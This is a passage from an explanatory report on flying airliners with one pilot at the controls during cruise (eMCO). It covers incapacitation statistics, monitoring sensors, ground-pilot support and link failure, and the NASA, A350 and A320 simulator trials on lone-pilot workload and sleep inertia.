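A pilot who misheard an altitude will probably find nothing wrong when checking the setting, because it matches what the pilot thinks the controller said. A second pilot may have heard the same message correctly. Rutten and colleagues therefore give little weight to self-checking as a replacement for the second pilot, although it may work for some tasks.

Software can do some of the second pilot's checking. If a controller sends an altitude by data link, a computer can compare it with the pilot's setting more reliably than a tired person can. But it would be poor at judging whether the captain was right to continue towards a distant airport with a sick passenger. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that makes up for the missing check across all tasks.

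On a twin-engined aircraft, a pilot who shuts down the wrong engine during a fire is left with only the burning one. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Report on pilot incapacitation management* that an aircraft used for eMCO must be able to handle an engine fire by itself, since the lone pilot might already have collapsed.

The second pilot is harder to replace when a fault triggers no warning. False satellite signals, for example, can shift the displayed position without setting off an alarm. Rutten and colleagues say that noticing this depends on a pilot's training, experience and alertness. A second pilot adds another chance to notice the error, though not a fully independent one when both pilots are looking at the same false position.

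### Help from the ground

Of the three substitutes, only a pilot on the ground offers another trained pilot's judgement. Matessa and colleagues describe three kinds of work for ground staff in NASA's concept. The first is ordinary dispatch. The second is routine help for several aircraft in turn, such as reading a checklist or working out how much fuel a delay will use. The third is full-time support for one aircraft in difficulty. In that role, the ground pilot could change the route in the flight management system or send headings, speeds and altitudes to the autopilot.

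NASA considered two ways of organising the ground operators. In a hybrid unit, every operator can do all three jobs. When an aircraft has a serious problem, its operator keeps it and hands their other flights to colleagues. In a specialist unit, ground associates look after many normal flights and pass one with a problem to a ground pilot, who may have been on standby or doing other work.

In the hybrid unit, the person who already knows the flight stays with it, but everyone in the unit needs a pilot's skills, and several other aircraft are handed over during an emergency. The specialist unit needs fewer pilots and probably fewer expensive control stations, but its ground pilot starts with no knowledge of the flight and needs a briefing just when the captain is busiest.

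Either unit could include a "harbor pilot", named after the local expert who guides ships into port. This person would know the airspace around a city such as New York and help one arriving or departing flight at a time. In an example for Chicago, the harbor pilot contacts the captain about 100 nautical miles before the descent begins, takes over the radio and the computer entries, and stays until the aircraft reaches the gate. This seems the most promising of NASA's ideas because it provides help when the workload is heavy, at times the airline can predict. The harbor pilot could also follow the chart while the captain taxis in fog.

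The amount of help depends on the state of the captain and the flight. A healthy captain on a normal flight would rely mostly on the automation and ask for a dedicated ground pilot if something went wrong. A ground pilot who had taken over from a collapsed captain might need help from others on the ground if the aircraft also had a fault.

The number of aircraft one person can support is still a guess. Huddlestone and colleagues report that NASA's later goal was 12 aircraft per ground operator, based on conceptual work without experimental data. An average would also be a poor guide to staffing, because a thunderstorm over a large airport could leave dozens of lone captains asking for full-time support at once. An airline that employed enough ground pilots for such a storm would lose much of the saving from smaller crews.

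*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) dismisses permanent one-to-one support from the ground because it offers no benefit over two pilots in the cockpit and makes communication harder. It also warns that people who watch several uneventful flights may get bored and then face a sudden rush of work. This problem is already familiar in cockpits.

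### If the data link fails

Ground support depends on a fast, reliable connection. Matessa and colleagues put the delay on military links at 40 seconds at the time of writing. For single-pilot passenger flights 20 years later, they set a target of 0.3 seconds, with reliability a thousand times better. A 40-second delay might be acceptable for sending a new route, but it is too long for telling a captain to stop before crossing an active runway.

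The link also has to be secure. The text-message system that airlines used for data had no authentication or encryption, so an attacker could send a pilot a false clearance. A pilot may question a strange message, but if the link can command the autopilot directly, an attacker who breaks into it could do much more damage.

If the link to the ground fails while the captain is well, Matessa and colleagues require the captain and the automation to be able to land safely without the ground, and perhaps to complete the flight. If the automation fails, the captain and the ground staff must be able to manage without it. So the ground can make the captain's work easier, but it cannot be the only source of anything a safe landing depends on.

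When the captain has collapsed and the link is down, the onboard software has to divert and land the aircraft alone, as in the high column of the earlier diversion table. The dispatcher sees that data has stopped coming from only this aircraft, tries other ways to reach it and alerts air traffic control. The dispatcher then runs the same route-planning software as the aircraft, sees that the new track matches one of the software's suggestions, and tells controllers where the flight is probably going. Nobody on the ground learns what happened to the captain until the chief steward calls by mobile phone from the runway.

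Two unrelated failures at once would be extremely rare, but a cockpit fire could disable both the captain and the radios. This possibility weakens the main attraction of moving the second pilot to the ground. Huddlestone and colleagues favour a ground pilot partly because it avoids the need for much advanced onboard automation, but the aircraft would still need a lot of that automation in case it lost contact with the ground.

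### How often do pilots become incapacitated?

The commonly quoted rate of sudden and complete incapacitation, about one per million flight hours, is the upper estimate for pilots aged 55 to 64. The lower estimate for that group is 0.06 per million flight hours, which is also the upper estimate for pilots under 45.

Rutten and colleagues took these estimates from a model based on the general population. It uses deaths from heart and circulatory disease for the lower figure and hospital admissions for the upper one, with a reduction because airline pilots are healthier than average. The figures are therefore not a count of events in cockpits. An American count does exist, and it falls within the range. Matessa and colleagues cite 39 cases among airline pilots between 1993 and 1998, or 0.45 per million flying hours. (The European report on single-pilot operations gives this as 0.45 per 10 million,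 which is a slip.)

An airline might make 100,000 eMCO flights a year, each with five hours of solo flying. If all its pilots were aged 55 to 64, it would expect one sudden collapse at the controls every two years on the upper estimate, or one every 33 years on the lower. A single airline could go a long time without a case, but a regulator responsible for many airlines could not count on that.

The medical rules already depend on the second pilot. Aviation doctors often use a "1 percent rule", under which an airline pilot may have at most a 1 percent chance of incapacitation in the coming year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about one in a million per hour. Only a tenth of a one-hour flight, just after take-off and just before landing, counts as critical, which reduces the risk to one in ten million. The calculation also allows for the second pilot failing to save the aircraft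 in one case out of 100, so the final risk is one crash in a billion hours. Second pilots did better in simulator trials, where only one in 400 uncomplicated incapacitations ended in a crash.

In a single-pilot airliner, something else would have to provide that hundredfold reduction. Under eMCO the reduction remains at take-off and landing, where the rule most depends on it. That makes eMCO a much easier case, but Simons (2025) warns that a sudden loss of consciousness in cruise might still be catastrophic if nobody wakes the resting pilot in time. ALPA's *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025) calls for a new way of assessing medical risk before airlines fly large aircraft under eMCO.

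Accident records support the value of a second pilot, with some reservations. Rutten and colleagues cite American data for 1980 to 1989 that include 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on flights with one pilot. Matessa and colleagues report ten fatal accidents after an incapacitation in Australian records from 1975 to early 2006, all on flights with one pilot. The Australian investigators, the ATSB, considered the overall risk low but found that a heart attack made a fatal accident more likely.

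These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference. A lone charter pilot who felt faint and landed safely may never have told anyone, whereas a crash always gets into the records. Also, few small aircraft of the time could have landed themselves. Even so, 51 recoveries out of 51 is a high standard for any replacement to meet.

### Noticing that a colleague is unwell

Collapse is the most obvious form of incapacitation, but a pilot may also be slow, confused or preoccupied while still talking and moving normally, and may not realise that anything is wrong. Airlines train crews to suspect incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond properly to two remarks, or to one remark when the aircraft is well off its expected path.

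The usual benchmark for detecting incapacitation comes from a 1971 simulator study. Crew members took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues want any detection system for eMCO to match this performance. One experiment from more than 50 years ago is a rather thin basis for a standard, but nobody has shown that a machine can do as well across the same range of conditions.

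Partial incapacitation is also far more common. The European project surveyed pilots through airlines and unions in late 2023 and used 6,300 responses. Of the 4,161 that described a usable type of incapacitation or impairment, 39 percent mentioned fatigue and 28 percent stomach illness. On average, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours.

The respondents also reported taking control because of a colleague's total incapacitation about once in 20 years of flying. At their average of roughly 500 hours a year, that is once in 10,000 hours, about 100 times the upper medical estimate of one in a million. This rate is unreliable because a few people gave enormous numbers and the respondents chose to take part. But much of the gap probably comes from how pilots define incapacitation, because Rutten and colleagues found that they also count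 fatigue. The medical estimate is right for sudden collapse, but it seriously underestimates how often a pilot needs a colleague to step in.

### Why sensors fall short

Each type of sensor has a weakness. Cameras can measure blinking and eyelid closure without touching the pilot, but sunglasses, changing light or a turned head can spoil the reading. Some eye trackers need up to an hour of calibration. Electrodes on the chest measure heart activity accurately, but movement and even talking disturb the signal. A wristband is more comfortable but less accurate.

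Brain sensors can distinguish concentration from drowsiness. Medical versions may need dozens of electrodes, usually with conductive gel, and electromagnetic fields interfere with them. Simpler sets fit into headphones or on the forehead. An infrared method that measures blood oxygen in the brain is more robust, but it responds slowly and takes a long time to calibrate.

Even with better hardware, a sensitive monitor would produce many false alarms, and a cautious one might not react until the pilot had been asleep or dead for several minutes. Suppose a monitor gives one false alarm every 10,000 hours and a pilot collapses once every million hours. The monitor would wake the resting pilot needlessly 100 times for every real collapse, and crews would soon learn to doubt it.

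Partial incapacitation happens often enough that more of the alarms could be genuine, but it is the kind the sensors detect least well. A raised heart rate may mean illness, stress or a busy few minutes. The second pilot can see that a colleague is pale and sweating, notice that the last instruction made no sense, and ask what is wrong. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that covers every aspect of incapacitation. They add that European privacy law or pilots' refusal may rule out medical monitoring.

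Another method is to monitor the pilot's actions. Boeing has a system that displays a message if nobody has touched certain controls or the radio for a set time. Airbus worked on a similar system in the early 2000s, and a trial with 28 pilots on 28 flights showed that control inputs alone were not a reliable sign of fatigue. Inactivity is hard to interpret because a healthy pilot may have nothing to press for long stretches of the cruise.

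The aircraft could prompt the pilot to press a button every few minutes, as many trains do with their drivers. This would detect most complete collapses, possibly better than any medical sensor. But people can learn to press a button almost without thinking, and a train driver's foot can hold a pedal down even after the driver passes out, as happened before the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia.

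Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, they would discover it after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as the colleague took in the 1971 study. They might miss subtle confusion, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew. Rutten and colleagues see these visits as a useful supplement, partly because conversation relieves boredom.

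The long military transport missions that Boeing studied would need similar monitoring. Matessa and colleagues point out that keeping two pilots on the flight deck would avoid most of this development but would leave the crew with much less rest.

### Sleep at the controls

Fatigue is the most common impairment that pilots report. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports that, in the latest large survey, 76.8 percent of about 7,200 pilots in 32 countries had experienced at least one microsleep, a brief involuntary sleep, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The survey ran from 4 August to 7 September 2026 and covered the busy summer season.

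The ECA, the European pilots' association, commissioned the consultancy Baines Simmons to analyse the answers. The ECA also promoted the survey, and pilots volunteered online, so those with a complaint about fatigue may have been more likely to respond. Leff (2026), in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, points out that the question also covered pilots whose heads had nodded or who had "fought to keep your eyes open", so the headline figure is not the share who fell asleep. ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023) reported a similar figure, 75 percent, from an earlier survey, but getting a similar result twice doesn't correct for a biased sample.

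Over the four weeks, 34.1 percent of pilots at low-cost airlines reported five or more such episodes, compared with 19.6 percent at network airlines, which operate most long-haul flights. The reported rates are therefore highest where eMCO is least relevant. Even if the true share of pilots who nod off is half the headline figure, though, drowsiness is a routine hazard, and today a second pilot is normally there to notice it.

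The second pilot can fall asleep too. SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation* describes a flight on which both pilots slept and missed calls from air traffic control for almost half an hour, until the captain woke up. A second pilot is also little protection when the same cause affects both pilots. In the Helios Airways accident of 2005, lack of oxygen incapacitated both. In such cases, an automatic alarm or emergency descent would be a better safeguard than a third person, who would be exposed to the same cabin air.

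### Ten minutes with nobody in control

In February 2024, the first officer of a Lufthansa A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville became incapacitated while the captain was out of the cockpit using the toilet. The aircraft flew for about ten minutes on autopilot alone, according to the Spanish investigators' final report, described by Dubois in *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*. The captain tried to get back in with the door code and got no response. The first officer, who was visibly ill, eventually opened the door from inside, and the captain took over and diverted to Madrid.

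Supporters and opponents of eMCO can both use this case. The autopilot kept the aircraft safe in cruise for far longer than the 90 seconds a colleague would probably have needed to notice the problem. But no system on board called the captain back, and the locked door delayed him once he returned. If the aircraft had lost cabin pressure during those ten minutes, the first officer could not have responded. At 35,000 feet, a person without an oxygen mask can act sensibly for only about 15 to 30 seconds.

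The case also shows that having two pilots lets either one leave to use the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, about as long as the planned solo period. Matessa and colleagues suggest that a ground operator could watch a single-pilot flight closely during such a break. Under eMCO, a pilot who cannot wait would have to wake a colleague, who would then need time to become fully alert.

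A pilot who returns to the cockpit to take over from a sick colleague must find out whether the aircraft is safe, keep the sick pilot away from the controls, arrange medical help and decide where to land. A flight attendant or a pilot travelling as a passenger could help, and some single-pilot concepts include training such a person as a back-up. Rutten and colleagues object that the airline would need such a person on every flight and would have to keep their skills up to date. Systems that automatically take control from an incapacitated pilot avoid this problem but raise the question of when a machine should be allowed to do so.

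### When the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The French accident investigation office, the BEA, concluded that he had planned the crash.

The detectors for illness would have been of little use because the co-pilot was conscious and operating the controls. A ground pilot might have noticed the strange altitude setting, and software might have recognised that the descent led into a mountain, but neither could have stopped the descent without the authority to override him.

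Medical examinations are a weak defence as well. Rutten and colleagues estimate that they miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots fear losing their licences and can easily guess the desired answers on a questionnaire. Automated monitoring might make this worse if pilots saw every sensor as a threat to their jobs.

After the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it let airlines decide whether to do this after assessing the risks. The second person did not have to be a pilot. Cabin crew cannot land an airliner, but they can open the door for the captain, and this is the one function for which they may be the best of the three substitutes.

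Flight 9525 had two pilots, so a normal crew does not guarantee protection. Two pilots provide that protection only while both are in the cockpit, and under eMCO one would be away for two hours or more at a time. A flight attendant could sit in for all of that time, but the airline would then need to spare a member of the cabin crew to cover for the resting pilot.

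## How well do pilots cope when left alone with today's automation?

On most solo stretches of cruise, the pilot would stay well and little would happen, but occasionally a lone pilot would face a fault or a sick passenger. NASA and the FAA simulated such events with Boeing 737 crews in Oklahoma City, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) did so with Airbus crews as part of the European study. Both studies used simulators of present-day cockpits.

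### NASA's three set-ups

In the American experiment, 36 pilots from five airlines flew a simulated 737-800 from Denver to Albuquerque. In the first set-up, a captain and first officer worked together as usual. In the second, which was close to eMCO, one pilot stayed seated wearing a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the flight, then rejoined the other pilot after a failure. In the third, one pilot flew alone from the left seat. The pilots brought their own airlines' checklists and had no special training or equipment for flying alone.

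*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises the main results, which NASA published in September 2017. Each crew flew normal trips and six with failures, including unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak and a runaway rudder trim that took considerable physical effort to control. Every lone pilot landed safely. That counts in favour of single-pilot flying, though a few dozen landings provide very little evidence about an accident rate.

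The set-ups differed more in how well the pilots did the work. When something failed, workload was significantly higher for a pilot alone than in either of the other set-ups. Lone pilots dropped tasks and left out steps to keep up. Crews of two also made mistakes, but they used checklists more consistently and accurately and held the flight path better. NASA found more errors among lone pilots than among crews with a resting member, though it had not finished analysing the errors when it published.

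Two pilots together also knew more than one pilot alone. Some crews remembered that Grand Junction, a little-used airport in Colorado, was a suitable place to land, or thought of running the engines at unequal thrust to help balance the fuel. A list of the second pilot's tasks would omit such contributions, because nobody can predict what knowledge a flight will need.

The pilots rated normal flights with one pilot resting about as safe as flights with both working. They rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong, and both smaller crews as unacceptable when there was a failure. These are opinions from people whose jobs are at stake, so they should count for less than the checklist results. But the pilots did distinguish between the two proposals, and some thought resting during cruise could help with fatigue. One had no objection if the resting pilot could return within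 90 seconds.

### A broken shaft and a confusing panel

One of the six failures shows the effect of the extra workload. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe flights on which the shaft driving the left generator broke at 36,000 feet, about 15 minutes before the descent. The right generator could not carry the whole load, and the auxiliary generator was already out of service, so the aircraft automatically cut power to some equipment. The cuts followed a changing pattern that pilots do not normally study, with no explanation in the cockpit.

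Several warning lights came on, and three had their own checklists. In the important checklist, for the light marked DRIVE, the pilot disconnects the broken drive before it causes more damage or a fire. Each set-up had six runs.

| | Two pilots | One resting at first | One alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the DRIVE checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Completed it before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
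| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Put on oxygen masks after losing pressure | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Average safety rating (1 is best, 7 is worst) | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

One lone pilot ran no checklist because flying the aircraft, talking to controllers and dealing with the electrical faults took up all his attention. The cabin lost pressure when the air-conditioning units kept tripping off and nobody reset them. In the worst case in which masks were not worn, the alarm sounded at 15,420 feet and the aircraft took 219 seconds to descend to 10,000 feet. Some pilots said that in a real aircraft their ears would have warned them earlier, so the simulator probably exaggerated this problem.

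With six runs per set-up, a difference of three to one could easily be due to chance. Lone pilots rated their workload at 67 out of 100, against 42 and 47 in the other set-ups, but that gap was not statistically significant for this one failure. The failure happened close to the planned destination, with the route already loaded, and Kramer and colleagues think a failure at a less convenient moment might have produced a bigger difference.

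A third of the normal crews never completed the right checklist either. The panel showed them a dozen consequences of the broken shaft without identifying the cause. A second pilot partly made up for this weakness in the cockpit, and a display that identified the failed part would help any crew. NASA's researchers called existing automation "strong, silent and yet brittle" and wanted systems that could take on whole tasks from pilots and keep them informed.

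In the set-up with a resting pilot, that pilot returned wide awake exactly two minutes after the alert. All but one of those crews waited until then to start their first checklist. A pilot who had really been asleep would have kept them waiting much longer.

### Nine crews over the Atlantic

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports an experiment with a longer wait. In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The co-pilot, usually a senior first officer, stayed at the controls while the captain went to a briefing room or the coffee bar. The researchers assigned the roles this way so that the lone pilot would not be a captain making a captain's decisions.

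When the co-pilot pressed the call button, a member of staff brought the captain back within two or three minutes. Until 15 minutes after the call, the captain could read the displays and listen to the co-pilot's account, but could not operate anything or take part in decisions. This delay simulated sleep inertia, the period of impaired thinking just after waking.

Each crew flew two scenarios. In the first, a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew called ten minutes after the start to say that a passenger felt dizzy. At 20 minutes he was unconscious. By 30 minutes he had come round, and a doctor on board thought him stable. At 35 minutes he was critically ill, and the doctor wanted to land as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to divert, got worse until the airport closed, and only the co-pilot received the notices about it.

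The second scenario was a flight from Munich to San Francisco, starting at the edge of the North Atlantic. After ten minutes, one of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated, and the co-pilot had to shut down its pumps. As the captain sat down again, the other system began losing fluid. The crew was left with an electrical backup and a red instruction to land as soon as possible, and the aircraft now needed much more distance to land. Iceland and Scotland were about equally far away. The autopilot kept working throughout.

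### Who picks the airport?

In eight of the 18 runs, the co-pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return and wait out the 15 minutes. On a stricter count, six co-pilots decided before the captain was back in the seat. In four of the eight cases, the crew later chose a different airport.

One of those changes corrected a plain mistake. A co-pilot set off for Lisbon after missing the notice that it was closed. He noticed the error himself while explaining his choice to the captain, who helped mainly by needing an explanation, and they went to Faro instead. The mistake lost them only a few minutes, but it could have been worse if he had found out on the approach. In another crew, the returning captain was the one who first picked Lisbon without noticing the closure, and they ended up heading for Rabat.

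The other three changes came in the hydraulic scenario and were less clearly improvements. In two of them, the crew switched from a nearer airport to London, about an hour further on. Three crews had calculated their landing distance without the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft by directing engine thrust forwards, even though the failure had not affected the reversers. They got distances above 3,400 metres, more than any nearby runway offered. (Niedermeier and Buch write that all three crews then went to London, but their table of final choices shows only two.) Leaving out the reversers gives a safety margin on the runway, but flying for another hour with two failed hydraulic systems is also risky. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had left the reversers out on purpose or forgotten them.

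In two of the four cases where the crew changed the airport, the lone pilot's original choice may have been good, and the crew may have given it up after a doubtful calculation that both pilots accepted. The four changes therefore can't all be counted as a captain correcting a lone pilot's error. The crews had to enter the hydraulic failure into the landing software by hand, and the pilots suggested that the aircraft transfer it automatically. Some airlines already have this function, which would help a crew of two as much as a pilot alone.

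Waiting for the captain could also delay a diversion. One co-pilot kept flying towards Iceland, away from the British airports, so that the captain could help decide, while the red instruction to land stayed on the screen. Captains said afterwards that they wanted to be involved in any diversion because they are responsible for the flight. One first officer agreed that the decision was not his to make, but found 15 minutes a long time to wait and wanted permission to start the diversion. The co-pilot could turn the aircraft at once, but lacked full authority to choose a destination and was not responsible for the choice.

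The pilots could settle part of this before the captain leaves. Niedermeier and Buch suggest that they discuss possible airports and their weather, and that the lone pilot might then be allowed to start a diversion the captain has already approved. This is sensible and takes little effort. It would have worked well for the hydraulic failure, but less well when Lisbon closed after the captain had gone.

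### Workload from zero to ten

The co-pilots rated the mental demand of their time alone on a scale from zero to ten. The median was 3.0 for the medical emergency and 7.9 for the hydraulic failure, but individual ratings of the hydraulic failure varied widely, with two co-pilots giving it ten and two giving it zero.

Part of the spread came from the pilots' own choices. One crew in the medical scenario chose Porto Santo, an airport so close that they had to descend steeply with the speed brakes out. They sent a message asking about medical care there and never checked for a reply. The crew's co-pilot rated the mental demand at 8.5, the highest in the scenario, although nothing was wrong with the aircraft.

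Low workload ratings do not prove that a pilot was coping well. One co-pilot rated his workload close to zero in both scenarios, and his crew was one of the two that flew on to London. He may have been exceptionally calm, or he may have missed some reasons to worry. A questionnaire cannot distinguish between these, and neither could software that relied on a pilot's own rating to decide when to help.

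A more objective sign of strain came seconds after the first hydraulic warning, when one co-pilot, flying alone, accidentally switched off the autopilot. This triggered a second alert, which made him notice and switch it back on. He blamed his workload. The aircraft was never in danger, but he caught the mistake through an alert that the designers happened to have provided.

The ratings probably understate the load of working alone for the full 15 minutes, because in 11 of the 18 runs the captain broke the rule to leave the co-pilot alone, by calculating landing distances, typing into the computers or joining in the decision. The researchers had agreed in advance not to stop captains who did this. Pilots called the fixed wait artificial, and several thought adrenaline would wake them faster in an emergency. Some co-pilots, though, appreciated working through the checklists without the captain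 interrupting.

The captains had not been asleep, so their impatience may not show how a newly woken captain would react. A drowsy captain might be content to sit and watch, or he might feel ready long before he was. Rutten and colleagues warn that people who have just woken judge their own fitness poorly. Either way, a safety case for eMCO cannot depend on a captain sitting idle for a quarter of an hour while a colleague deals with two failed hydraulic systems.

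### Four minutes after waking

A smaller European experiment let pilots actually sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested five crews in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig. The crews arrived at 3:00 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6:30 a.m. the first officer settled down to sleep in his cockpit seat, with earplugs, a sleeping mask and electrodes on his face, while the captain flew alone.

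The captain's solo period lasted the planned two and a half hours for two crews. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The two uninterrupted crews faced the same closure and fire about 40 minutes after the solo period ended, when the first officer had long been awake.

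The newly woken crews were about as quick as the others. On average, they released the first fire extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0 for the others, and the second after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. They took longer to clear the fire warning from the screen, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step is not urgent.

This is only mildly reassuring. The test measured speed, but the researchers' own literature review found that sleep inertia harms accuracy more. The electrodes worked on two of the three woken pilots, who had slept for 38 minutes on average and woke from the lightest stage of sleep. Waking from deep sleep, or in the middle of the night, would probably be worse. A fire checklist is also well rehearsed, unlike a choice between three imperfect airports.

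One of the three woken first officers said that he was not fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could, with more effort than usual. The first officer was right to say so, and procedures have to allow for the possibility that the second pilot may be back in the cockpit but still unable to help. Another captain slowed down after the closure to give his colleague time to wake up, and later wondered whether being considerate in this way might lead to unsafe decisions elsewhere.

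According to Rutten and colleagues, the scientific literature shows that impairment after waking can last up to 35 minutes. European guidance for today's cockpit naps allows 20 minutes for recovery, and the A350 experiment allowed 15. Nobody knows how much this impairment varies between people or which tasks a pilot could safely do in the meantime. Washing the face or hearing noise may shorten it, but researchers have not properly tested either with flight crews.

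Some emergencies would require a response in less than 15 minutes. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within seconds. Rutten and colleagues are not sure this is possible. In a fire, they expect the lone pilot to wake the colleague immediately and perhaps send him to fight it, even if he is still sleepy.

### Alone, bored and nearly asleep

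Four of the five captains in the A320 trial reported high fatigue while alone at the controls. After an hour and a half, the two who flew the full period averaged 8.5 on a nine-point scale of sleepiness. Both then gave their workload the lowest possible score, and boredom was six out of seven. Several captains believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

The captains had slept too little beforehand and could not have coffee or food. The study also had no comparison crews in which both pilots stayed awake, and the early start would have caused some of this tiredness even with a second pilot awake. But some of what the captains described clearly came from being alone. With nobody to talk to, they asked for extra weather reports, changed the lighting and counted down to the next questionnaire. They also kept still and called the cabin less often than they would have liked, to avoid waking the first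 officer beside them. A bunk outside the cockpit would at least remove the risk of waking the first officer.

One captain said that after a long time alone he might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the colleague who had just woken up. In the two uninterrupted crews, the first officers slept for 99 minutes on average, but only one was clearly less tired than his captain afterwards. The other was just as tired as his captain. The benefit of a nap may take an hour to appear, longer than the test lasted.

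Most of the pilots thought two and a half hours was too long to be alone at the controls, mainly because they might need the toilet. Shorter turns would help with that and with boredom, but would mean more handovers and more time spent waking up. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the length of a turn might vary with the time of day and how tired the crew is.

### When to wake the other pilot

A lone pilot who calls a colleague back is choosing to share work that until then was divided between the pilot and the automation. But the colleague may be unable to help for 15 to 35 minutes, in which time an airliner covers roughly 120 to 280 nautical miles (220 to 520 km). The pilot therefore has to predict the workload half an hour ahead, which is much harder than noticing that it is too high now.

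Co-pilots in the A350 medical scenario differed widely in when they called the captain. Two called after the first message from the cabin, two after the second, and the other five after the fourth, when the doctor asked to land. The earliest call came 12.5 minutes into the scenario and the latest after 38 minutes. Under the 15-minute rule, a captain called only after the doctor's request could not join the decision until 15 minutes after it had become urgent.

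Those who called for help early said they expected the workload to rise and wanted time to talk it through. Three of the four rated the mental demand of their solo time at three or below, and the exception was the co-pilot who went to Porto Santo. Those who waited said their priority was to reach the destination rather than abandon a flight at the first sign of illness. Pilots in both groups thought experience makes people wait longer. If they are right, requiring more experienced pilots for solo flying, as the manufacturers' plans did, could delay the call for help.

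A clear rule makes it easier to decide when to call the resting pilot. In the hydraulic scenario, an amber caution was on the list of reasons to call the captain, and all nine co-pilots did so within a few minutes. One dealt with the most urgent checklist items first, which is easy to defend. But the captains in the A320 trial still hesitated to wake the first officer, even though they quickly recognised that a closed airport was on their list. The more events go on the list, the less sleep the resting pilot will get.

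The pressure to wait before calling the captain back would be greater on a real flight. First officers worried about waking a captain unnecessarily, whereas in the simulator the captain was only on a coffee break. Commercial pressure could be stronger still. If airlines were granted the longer duty hours that would make eMCO profitable, and an interrupted rest no longer counted towards them, the crew might not be allowed to continue to the destination. Waking a colleague could then mean diverting a few hundred passengers. Several pilots said that weighing this up would itself add to their workload.

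A pilot flying alone must also decide when to end the solo period, and being tired, overloaded or slightly ill makes it harder to decide well. No one else is there to point out the problem. Several of the A320 captains thought they had dozed off, but none ended the solo period because of it, though one said he would soon have done so.

### Getting back into the flight

Once the second pilot is awake, the two have to start working together again. Captains in the A350 trial said they caught up quickly because the screens list current faults and their consequences. But while they could see which pumps were off, they couldn't see what the co-pilot had already tried or ruled out. One captain wanted a box on his main display summing up what had happened while he was away.

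In the hydraulic scenario, the captains rated their own awareness during the 15-minute wait at a median of 46.9 on a scale from 4 to 70, while the co-pilots rated theirs at 32.8. The captains had just walked in, so they were unlikely to know more than the co-pilots, who were dealing with the fault. The captains' ratings fell to 38.6 once they had to take part in the work, which suggests that they had known less than they thought.

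A good briefing should close that gap. In Rutten and colleagues' recommended procedure, the lone pilot first completes any urgent actions while the returning pilot reads the displays. They go through what has happened and agree who does what only once the returning pilot is properly awake. Existing European rules for cockpit naps call for an "appropriate briefing" but don't specify its contents.

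Crews tended to skip the briefing when they were busiest. According to the A350 records, crews completed it in six of the nine medical runs but only three of the nine hydraulic ones, though other crews exchanged some of the same information less formally. In the A320 trial, where the researchers had set no procedure for the briefing, the woken crews said they found it difficult to come together as a team.

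How the lone pilot briefs the captain also matters. A captain who hears a full explanation learns why the co-pilot chose an airport but may also adopt the co-pilot's mistakes. Studying the screens alone leaves the captain with a more independent view but without the co-pilot's reasoning. Niedermeier and Buch recommend that the two pilots go through the diversion decision again from the beginning, using a fixed method, even if the aircraft has already turned. The co-pilot who had chosen Lisbon found his mistake in much this way.

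### What the European study could conclude

Rutten and colleagues found equivalent safety unproven mainly because of sleep inertia, the lack of a cross-check and the difficulty of detecting that a lone pilot is incapacitated. The simulator trials provide weak support for the first two concerns. With nine and five crews, the trials were large enough to show that a problem can occur but far too small to estimate how often it would.

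The A350 trial also had no normal crews flying the same events. Some normal crews might also have overlooked the closure of Lisbon or left out the thrust reversers. NASA made that comparison and found that two pilots did better but still made plenty of mistakes. The research still lacks a study that uses NASA's design with a newer aircraft and a second pilot who has actually been asleep.

The result could also have been worse in an older cockpit. Several pilots said the hydraulic failure was manageable because the A350's autopilot kept working and its checklists were clear. They thought the same failure would have been much harder to handle in an A320 or A330. The aircraft's systems also identified both faults correctly. Crews suggested that a vaguer problem, less fuel or a closer airport would have made the test harder.

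None of these pilots had the equipment that manufacturers plan to add but have not disclosed, so the study's conclusion applies only to current cockpits. Software that recommends an airport, for example, might have kept the co-pilot away from Lisbon, if he still checked its recommendation.

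## How can one pilot keep effective control of a highly automated cockpit?

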